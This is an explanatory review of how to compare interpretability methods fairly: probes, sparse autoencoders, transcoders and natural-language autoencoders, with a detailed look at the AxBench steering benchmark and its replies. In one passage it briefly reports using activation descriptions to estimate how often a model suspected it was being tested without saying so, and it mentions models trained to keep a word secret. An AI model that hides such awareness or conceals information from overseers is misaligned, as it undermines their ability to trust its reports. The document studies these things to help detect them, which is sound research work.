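# Fair comparison between interpretability methods that produce different kinds of output

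## What the methods produce and what must match before they are compared

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools return different kinds of results, such as a yes-or-no verdict on a piece of text, a dictionary of several thousand directions, a wiring diagram or a paragraph of English. The field has no agreed way to compare these results and decide which tool works better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example. Feature dictionaries, circuits and steering vectors can all help a researcher steer a model, which means changing its output by adding to or setting its internal values while it runs. Yet researchers grade the dictionaries by how well they reconstruct those values, the circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they recover, and the steering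 vectors by how far they move the output.

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. An investigator can therefore record the residual stream, the attention block's output, or the MLP's output at the same layer.

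### The main families

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a tweet is happy. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are numbers fitted to the labels, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that a simple function can recover the property from the activation, but not that the network uses the property, since later layers may ignore it.

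A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. An encoder turns the activation h into a longer list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds the results to give an approximation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that pushes the strengths towards zero. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is called a latent.

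Latents have no names at first, so researchers typically show a language model some texts on which a latent is strong and some on which it is weak, then ask what the first group has in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming as the slowest stage of the process and the stage at which the process becomes less reliable.

Like an SAE, a transcoder has a sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore imitates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Barez and colleagues report that when a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts.

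A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and sometimes of the connections between them, that a researcher believes carries out a task. Researchers usually find circuits by ablation. They replace one part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, run the model again, and measure how much worse it does at the task. They keep the parts that matter for performance. These parts are often whole attention heads or MLP blocks, so a circuit can show where a computation happens without showing what any part represents.

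An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are latents or neurons, and its edges estimate how much one node affects another. With cross-layer transcoders, an edge's weight depends on how strongly the source latent fires and how closely the direction it writes aligns with the direction the target latent reads. The procedure freezes the model's attention pattern for that prompt to keep this calculation linear. The graph therefore doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, which may be what an investigator wants to know.

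The newest tools describe activations in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how much training they need. Patchscopes needs none. The researcher inserts an activation into a prompt and has an ordinary language model continue the text. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are trained on question-and-answer pairs, then answer users' questions about an activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn from reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in writing and a second, shortened copy to turn the description back into the activation. The reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The user of an NLA reads whatever the description contains,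 without asking a question.

| Family | What the user gets | What the researcher supplies | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A prediction of one property per activation | Labelled examples | Accuracy on the labels |
| SAE | A few active latents per activation | Unlabelled activations, and names for the latents later | Reconstruction error at a given sparsity |
| Transcoder | A few active latents that predict a layer's output | Inputs and outputs of the layer | Error in predicting the output |
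| Circuit | A subset of parts for one task | A task dataset and substitute values for ablation | Faithfulness at a given size |
| Attribution graph | A weighted graph for one prompt | A prompt, and a trained dictionary or the model's neurons | Agreement between edge weights and the effects of real interventions |
| Tools that use words | A description or an answer | A second language model, trained or not | Reconstruction error, or accuracy of the answers |

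### Why the usual scores do not line up

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.9, an SAE explains 0.9 of the variance in the activations, and a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. Researchers can't rank the three by these scores, because each score measures something different. The probe classifies nine in ten labelled examples correctly, where guessing would get five if the labels are evenly split. The SAE leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, and that tenth may contain the property of interest. The circuit keeps nine tenths of the model's performance on one dataset when the researcher ablates everything outside it.

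*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a precise reason. It describes any interpretability method by three choices: a distribution of queries about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E_q [ D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q) ]

For a probe, the queries concern which label goes with an activation, the explanations are linear maps, and D is a classification loss. For a circuit, the queries concern what the model outputs when everything outside the candidate circuit is ablated, the explanations are subgraphs, and D is a divergence between two output distributions. Both scores are averages of the same form, but they average different quantities.

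A method's own score can also improve without its output becoming more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some early NLA runs, which skipped an initial stage of training on readable summaries, drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could decode but a person could not, while the share of variance explained went up. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a milder version of the problem in NLAs that stayed readable. They trained on an open model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 iterations and tested the descriptions during training. One test checked whether a description mentioned a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model had to answer at once, and another checked whether it helped to date a passage of old prose. Scores on both rose early in training and later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani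 and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced less useful ones. Barez and colleagues similarly note that SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably perform better in use.

### Putting the outputs to the same use

Methods that produce different kinds of output can be compared by using them all for the same downstream task. A downstream task uses a method's output to find a checkable answer and lies outside the method's own training objective. Bazzani and Mossing built several, including identifying the age group of a blog's author and identifying which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay has. The correct answers don't depend on any interpretability method, so a probe, a dictionary and a description in words could all be tested against them.

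Except perhaps for the probe, none of these methods gives an answer directly. Someone has to convert the output into one. With an SAE, they have to choose a latent, decide how to combine its strength across the tokens of a text, and set a threshold. With a graph or a description, a person or an AI agent has to read it and draw a conclusion. A method can fail because of this conversion step even when its output is sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to estimate how often a model suspected it was being tested without saying so in writing. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if a grader found the suspicion in any of them, a rule they call arbitrary. On one test scenario, the rule gave a lower rate than the model's own written remarks did, apparently in part because 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom landed near those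 remarks. Conversion also affects question-answering tools, whose scores in the same work shifted by about 10% either way when the researchers reworded the question.

Uplift is the improvement that a tool gives over the same user or agent without the tool. For a person predicting a model's behaviour, Barez and colleagues write it as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

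The second term depends on the user, so uplift measures a tool and a user together. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the hidden attributes of a text under 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. It did better with the descriptions for nearly every wording. A stricter measure of uplift would compare text plus descriptions with text alone. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, did far better with the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, which leaves a tool little to add. A study that finds uplift for a weak user therefore doesn't show that a strong user would gain anything.

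A control is a deliberately uninformative version of a method, and a meaningful score should distinguish it from the real one. A baseline, by contrast, is a serious rival method. The classic control for a probe trains the same classifier on random labels, and the probe's selectivity is its real accuracy minus the control's accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why chance is too weak a standard. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with every weight set at random. A simple probe on the activations still predicts sentiment with some success. Even a random network's activations retain a good deal of information about the input words, so accuracy above 50% is no evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment in training. Other controls shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or, for dictionaries, use random directions.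 These controls take little compute, and twenty runs are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, because the smallest p-value that B runs can give is 1/(B + 1).

When people interpret a method's output, the comparison also needs a control for their judgement. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) cites a study of an inherited heart disease in which biologists reviewed gene interactions that an algorithm had selected. They reviewed the top-ranked interactions blind, mixed with mid-ranked and random ones. Without the lower-ranked and random interactions, the algorithm would get credit for the reviewers' ability to find a plausible explanation for any pair of genes.

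### Matching the resources

Even when methods share a task, they differ in what they are allowed to use. A fair comparison has to match these allowances or, where it cannot, report them.

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, but choosing a latent for a named concept usually takes labelled examples, and a probe in the same comparison should get the same ones. Other forms of supervision are less obvious. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count as unsupervised because reconstruction drives their main training. Before that stage, however, both halves learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in the text. A method without access to such a model therefore starts with less supervision.

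An interpretability method takes time and computation to set up once, and more at every use. Barez and colleagues put the training of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the model's depth. For an NLA on the larger Gemma-3-27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, or roughly 576 chip-hours. These figures are not enough to rank the two methods, because the models differ and the transcoder covers every layer while the NLA covers one. A method that takes less computation to train can also take more overall once its use is counted. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.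 A linear probe needs one multiplication by a small matrix. Sanchez and Yu would also count the reviewer's hours, which may well be the largest item when graphs have hundreds of nodes.

The choice of layer and site alone can determine a result. Bazzani and Mossing studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. On six of the models, an NLA trained at layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, which it had not been trained on. A later version that reads 28 layers at once did better on the same six models. If a single-layer probe lost to this version, it would be partly because the probe had access to fewer layers. Token positions also matter. When the researchers averaged activations over wider windows, the secret word became harder to find, because it showed mostly at the start of the model's turn. Signs that the model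 had made something up became easier to find, until the window became longer than the invented passage.

Methods must also have the same permission to intervene on the model. Probes and SAE encoders can work from recorded activations alone. Circuit discovery usually requires running the model repeatedly with parts replaced, which provides causal evidence that recordings don't contain. If one method may intervene and another may only read activations, the gap between their results reflects the difference in access as well as the difference in method.

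Tuning effort is the allowance that published papers most often describe vaguely. SAE variants differ in how many settings need adjusting. The kind that keeps the k largest strengths mainly needs a value for k, while JumpReLU, which learns its thresholds, needs a penalty weight, starting thresholds and a further training parameter. Authors naturally spend longer tuning their own method than its rivals. Barez and colleagues add that the original SAE with the λ penalty now serves mostly as a baseline, and that this penalty shrinks the strengths even when a feature is clearly present. Part of any improvement over that baseline therefore comes from avoiding the shrinkage.

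In the conversion step, a researcher can use one conversion for all methods, for example the same agent with the same instructions, or look for the best conversion for each method. Using the same agent is closer to how a busy user would work, but it favours outputs that language models read easily. Tailoring the conversion is closer to what each method could achieve, but it reintroduces the problem of unequal tuning. Either choice is defensible if the researcher reports which one was used.

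### How many candidates someone searched

One allowance deserves arithmetic, because intuition handles it badly. Imagine a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each of which fires at random on half of all inputs, independently of the others and of anything a researcher might care about. The researcher has ten texts with yes-or-no labels and looks for a latent that fires on exactly the texts marked yes. One latent agrees with one label with probability 1/2, and with all ten with probability 1/1,024. Across the dictionary, the expected number of perfect matches is

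16,384 / 1,024 = 16

So about 16 meaningless latents will look like flawless detectors. With twenty labels the expected number drops to 16,384 / 1,048,576, or about 0.016.

Using twenty labels makes perfect matches unlikely to occur by chance, but near matches are still likely. A latent with at most two errors in twenty scores at least 90%, and 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 patterns of agreement meet that threshold. The expected number of such latents is 211/64, or about 3.3. Searching 30 layers, each with its own dictionary of this size, multiplies every expected count by 30, so the original ten labels would produce an expected 480 perfect matches.

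Real latents match evenly split labels by chance less often, because most fire on far fewer than half of all inputs. They are also correlated with one another, which does not change the expected number of chance matches but makes them occur in clusters. Even with these corrections, a larger search still makes spurious matches more likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the general result that when the data do not single out one explanation, the probability of a spurious discovery grows with the size and complexity of the space searched.

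The remedy is a held-out test, in which the researcher picks one latent using the first ten texts and then tries it on ten new ones. A latent that matched the first labels by chance will match about five of the new ones on average, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A latent that does track the property will continue to track it on the new texts. The researcher has to choose the latent before testing it on the new texts, because trying all 16 top-scoring latents on them and reporting the best one would be another round of selection.

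Fitting a probe means searching a continuum of directions, which inflates its score on the training examples even more than choosing a latent from a finite list does. When activations have thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit ten or twenty labels perfectly, whatever the labels are. Scoring a chosen latent and a fitted probe on the same held-out set allows a fair comparison.

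### Matching the purpose

Even when two methods have the same labels, budget and access, comparing them may not be useful, because people want them for different jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In the first, which includes SAEs, researchers split a network into components and then try to work out the role of each. In the second, which includes probes, they start from a role, such as representing truth or refusal, and look for the component that fills it.

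Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the user's side. The concept is an input in detection, as when a user asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output in discovery, as when a user asks which concepts predict whether readers will click on a headline. A concept can be "unknown" in this sense even if the researcher is familiar with it. They may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

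A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much the two jobs differ. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A probe for "the user is really Russian" would have been easy to train after this discovery, but nobody had a reason to train one before it.

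So SAEs may still be useful for discovery even if they lose at detection, as Peng and colleagues argue, but that usefulness has to be shown separately, against rival discovery methods and with its own score. Peng and colleagues hold that ordinary baselines are poorly equipped to list concepts that nobody has named, but a language model that reads the same headlines and proposes hypotheses is an obvious competitor, and anyone can check both sets of proposals against headlines that neither method has seen. Once a concept has a name, an ordinary detection test applies to it. There is some risk that researchers will use "discovery" to defend methods that lose at other tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework cannot stop researchers from choosing the task on which their favourite method does best, and requires only that they make the choice openly. Sanchez and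 Yu ask for somewhat more. They want researchers to name a specific task and a specific group of users whom the output should help. Such a statement is most useful when researchers make it before they see the scores.

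## Detecting and steering concepts: AxBench and the replies to it

Almost any method that ties a concept to a direction in a model's activations can be tested on detection and steering. In detection, the method decides whether a text contains the concept. In steering, it makes the model write about the concept unprompted. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison on steering in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They gave every method an encoder and a decoder, which an SAE already has. The logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's and lists the tokens that activation makes most likely, has only an encoder, so they built a decoder from an approximate inverse. A researcher can then raise one feature of an activation x, decode the result to get an edited activation x̂′, and let the model continue from it. Units of steering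 strength differ between methods, so they compared methods at equal edit size, ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer four small models toward ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. The logit lens and a trained variant of it generally got the topic into the text more often than SAEs or probes did, and asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of them. The test favoured the lenses, because success meant that a given word appeared and a lens's features are words or pieces of words. When the goal was to make the model write in French, the logit lens had no feature to increase. Bhalla and colleagues attributed the SAEs' weak results to noisy labels. For example, a latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes encoded beans. The probes had classified test sentences with 100% accuracy on every topic, yet they needed large edits to steer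 with reasonable success.

### How AxBench sets up the two tasks

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, put both tasks into one benchmark with far more concepts. They used the instruction-tuned versions of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, and Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 family. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes short automatic labels for SAE latents. Every concept in the benchmark therefore describes some latent in the SAE being tested. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. Methods that need training used 144 of these texts per concept, and other texts were used for testing.

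For detection, each method gives every test text a score, and the benchmark reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so the conversion step involves one fewer decision.

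For steering, the model receives ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acts as judge. It rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears (c), whether the response addresses the instruction (i) and whether it reads fluently (f). The score of a response is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

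and is zero if any rating is zero. A model that repeats the word "hair" forty times earns nothing, and neither does a model that writes a good poem without mentioning hair. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Every steering method also needs a strength, because a weak push has no effect and a strong one produces gibberish. Wu and colleagues tried a range of strengths on five instructions and reported the score of the best one on five others.

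The simplest method in the benchmark is difference-in-means, or DiffMean, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. The linear probe steers by adding its weight vector to the activation. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training only small matrices that are added to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for detection and steering jointly. The SAE appears in two versions. The plain one uses the latent whose label supplied the concept, and the other uses the latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts. In the table below, the detection figures come from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, and both columns average over the four combinations of model and layer.

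| Method | What it gets for each concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Training texts | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Training texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent from Neuronpedia | The latent with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen on training texts | Training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
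| Linear probe | Training texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Training texts | 0.914 | n/a |

### What the detection scores measure

The plain SAE does badly at detection, but mostly because it uses the wrong latent. Choosing the latent with labelled texts closes

(0.917 − 0.695) / (0.940 − 0.695) = 0.222 / 0.245 ≈ 91%

of the gap to the probe. In the four separate settings the share ranges from 82% to 97%. With 144 labels, the chance matches that spoil a search over ten texts are no longer a serious worry, and the test texts are separate anyway. So the dictionaries usually did contain a good detector for the concept, and Neuronpedia's label pointed to a different latent.

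The last row of the table shows a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and doesn't use the model's activations. It scores 0.914. The best-chosen latent beats it by 0.003 and the probe beats it by 0.026. Concepts in AxBench can therefore be detected largely from vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found something in the activations that a reader couldn't see in the text. The task also doesn't show whether latents help a classifier when labelled examples are scarce or noisy.

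### Why a good detector can be a bad lever

The probe comes within 0.002 of the best detection score and has the lowest steering score in the table. DiffMean, which detects about as well as the probe, steers more than twice as well. A small example shows how two directions can be alike for reading and different for writing. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

x = (s + n, n)

where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is some unrelated quantity that varies from text to text and averages zero. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers s exactly, so its weight vector is (1, −1). Adding that vector to an activation raises s by 2, but it also lowers n by 1. The model now has more of the concept and a disturbed value of something else. DiffMean gives (1, 0), because n averages out, and adding it raises s alone. As a detector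 it is worse here, since n adds noise to the reading.

Real activations contain many such unrelated quantities, so steering along a probe's direction can cause a lot of unwanted change. Tuning may also explain part of the gap between the probe's score of 0.098 and DiffMean's 0.239, because Wu and colleagues chose the probe's training settings for detection and then used the same probe to steer.

The SAE's results show a similar difference between the tasks. Using labelled texts to choose latents raises its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but barely changes its steering score, which goes from 0.165 to 0.157. A researcher who had seen only the detection scores would have expected steering to improve too.

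### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

The plain SAE used no labelled texts, while the probe, DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and LoRA all did. The matched comparison for detection is between the probe and the SAE whose latent the researchers chose using the same texts, and the probe leads by 0.023. The SAE also had an advantage, because the concepts came from labels for its own latents. A list from an encyclopedia would include concepts that no latent represents. Bhalla and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that an SAE's dictionary contains the feature a user wants.

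The same choice of concepts also hurt the SAE because the language model wrote its texts from the labels. If a label misdescribes its latent, a probe still learns to detect what the label describes, but the SAE has to detect it with a latent that represents something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are weak. The plain SAE's scores therefore depend on both the latent and the labelling procedure. This makes them the right measure for someone who plans to look up a latent on Neuronpedia and use it, but much less informative for a researcher who wants to know which directions the dictionary contains.

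Another complaint is that Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 2B model with SAEs that Google had trained on the base version. Latents learned on one version may not fit the other, but the scores show little sign of a penalty. SAE steering averages 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, for which Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. Prompting scores 0.715 on the 2B model and 1.074 on the 9B model, so the SAEs did better relative to prompting on the model with the mismatch. SAE detection also averages higher on the 2B model, at 0.745 compared with 0.645 on the 9B model. The two models differ in other respects, so the mismatch may still have done some harm, but it can't be the main reason for the poor result.

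Whether prompting belongs in the comparison depends on the purpose. Developers train instruction-tuned models to do what a prompt asks, which can make the baseline seem unfair, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?*. But prompting is the right baseline for anyone who just wants a model to talk about baseball, and *On representation steering*, a page on Zhengxuan Wu's Stanford website, advises always starting with it. A researcher who wants to know whether a latent stands for baseball learns nothing about the latent from a prompt, but can test its label by turning the latent up and reading the output. The natural comparison is then with another direction that supposedly represents the same concept. Even with prompting left out, the SAEs in AxBench steer worse than DiffMean, which takes two averages and a subtraction.

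A method that works on activations has since narrowly overtaken prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, averages 0.917 on the steering leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository, against 0.894 for prompting. However, HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer leads by 0.014 rather than 0.023.

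### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench steered with badly chosen latents. Automatic labels usually describe the texts on which a latent fires, whereas steering depends on what the latent does to the next tokens. They measure the two properties separately. For each latent, they apply the logit lens to its decoder direction and list the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent turned up, find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, and compute

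(1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unedited run. It needs no labelled texts and takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics card.

Two of the paper's examples show how a latent's input and output scores can differ. A latent at layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Turning it up has no effect at first, and at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

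Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of both Gemma models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, high output scores were common in the last third, and few latents had both. This could explain why better detection did not bring better steering in AxBench. Picking latents by how well they detect a concept tends to favour those that respond to the input, and most of those have little effect on the output.

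They then repeated AxBench's SAE steering on the 9B model, first with all the latents and then only with those whose output score was at least 0.1. The table shows the resulting scores beside figures from AxBench.

| 9B model | SAE in AxBench | SAE repeated, all latents | SAE repeated, output score ≥ 0.1 | ReFT-r1 in AxBench | LoRA in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.630 | 0.602 |
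| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.401 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but a large part of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, repeating the experiment with all the latents accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 increase in score, or 75%. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They also put the layer-20 score at 90.7% of the best method's, but that figure compares it with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher, and the layer-20 score is 87% of that.

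Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting point may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. They used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test responses and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one response has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings c = 2, i = 0 and f = 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with c = 0, i = 2 and f = 2. Under the first procedure, both responses score zero, and so does their average. Under the second, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. The second procedure can never give a lower result than the first, so comparing its scores with baselines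 that used the first, as the table does, is risky.

The filter also removes concepts from the test, because AxBench ties each concept to one latent. In the experiment on randomly sampled latents, a threshold of only 0.01 discarded about 60% of them. The filtered scores are averages over concepts that the SAE was likely to steer well, while the ReFT-r1 and LoRA scores, which Arad and colleagues copied from AxBench, cover all 500 concepts. Stanford NLP now lists the filtered SAE at 0.508, just below ReFT-r1 at 0.543, although the two averages cover different concepts and settings. A matched test would score the other methods only on the concepts that pass the filter, or search the SAE's dictionary for a better latent whenever the filter rejects one.

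The comparison within the SAE is better supported. Latents with high output scores steer better than latents with low ones, in the same experiment and under the same judge. A user can therefore identify, with little compute and before any steering, latents that will probably not work.

### Relabelling the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen focus on the labels. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fires and counted the latent as present if that share passed a threshold. They measured how well each latent's presence matched each tag with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. They dropped tags with little data and latents with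 output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

To test the pairs, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and rated the responses using AxBench's procedure. They set the latent to a fixed value at every token and added back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction error didn't also degrade the model's output. On several forums, SAE steering scored about as high as AxBench reports for LoRA. They had chosen their settings using layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the results on layer 17 and the other four forums are a check against overfitting.

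According to *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues selected the steering strength "independently for every concept", using five of the ten instructions. Arad and colleagues did the same in their repetition. Jørgensen and Hansen say, contrary to that paper, that AxBench used one strength for all latents, whereas they chose one for each pair. If that were so, part of their improvement would come from better-fitted strengths. They did have more data, since they generated 20 responses at each strength and repeatedly split them into four parts, so that each choice rested on 15 responses instead of five. This probably helped a little by making the choice less noisy.

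The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new concepts. They took its scores from AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had measured them in a different experiment on Neuronpedia's concepts. The new concepts appear to be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting, and it scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels. They suggest that the model understands the simpler tags better. LoRA might well have scored higher on them too. The selection also favours the SAE, since a tag enters the test only if some latent matches it closely, while LoRA can learn any tag for which someone has example texts. The result shows that SAEs can steer well on concepts that their dictionaries represent well. Showing parity with LoRA would require training LoRA on the same tags and scoring it on the same instructions.

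The comparison with prompting is better matched, because both methods were tested on the same concepts and instructions. Prompting still scored higher overall. On the concept rating alone, the gap nearly closed, but it stayed wide for 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels. This contrast is the reply's best evidence that turning up a latent with a good label produces the concept the label names.

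The SAE does worse on the other two ratings. With the latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it full marks for the concept and zero for the instruction, so the response scored zero overall. With the latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of controlled damage and don't recommend it for products.

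The judge also makes mistakes. When the latent for ornithology was turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge rated the concept as absent. A trial with Danish students found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another, though the sample was too small to rule out such a bias.

The two replies disagree about what makes a latent good for steering. Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs on which a latent fires are a weak predictor of how well it steers. Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents mainly by those inputs, and performance fell only modestly when they removed the output score from their procedure. When they restored the chosen latents' old Neuronpedia labels, these latents still steered better than random ones, so the new labels do not fully explain the result. Jørgensen and Hansen's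 much stricter selection may reconcile the findings, though neither paper tests this. They kept only the 50 closest matches, whereas AxBench needs a latent for every concept on its list, even if the best match is poor. A latent that fires throughout posts about baseball and rarely elsewhere may be more likely to represent the topic than one that merely fires on a word.

Both replies get their positive results from Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope dictionaries. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs, they could not steer it well. Neither reply tests single neurons as steering vectors, a baseline that needs no dictionary.

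## Classifying text from activations: SAE probes against ordinary probes

AxBench gave its detectors 144 clean examples of each concept, and counting words worked almost as well as reading activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for harder conditions in which an SAE might help in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They assembled 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. Some labels are plain facts, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, while others would be hard for a person to determine, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page.

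An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. A classifier trained on latents can therefore beat one trained on the raw activation only if the latents make the right rule easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues thought this plausible when data are scarce or unreliable. If one latent represents the concept, the classifier needs to fit only one weight, while an ordinary probe has to fit thousands and may fit chance patterns in the training texts instead.

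### How the SAE probe and its rivals work

For each text, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at layer 20 on the last token, by which point the model has read everything. The encoder of a Gemma Scope SAE turned this activation into latent strengths. For each latent i, they computed

d_i = | average strength on "yes" texts − average strength on "no" texts |

over the training texts. They kept the k latents with the largest d_i and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to those k strengths. They used k = 16, which leaves few enough latents to read through, and k = 128, which scores better. With dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, that makes six SAE probes.

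Choosing latents by d_i is a fairly crude conversion step. The formula doesn't rescale activation strengths, so it can miss a latent that separates the classes cleanly but always fires weakly.

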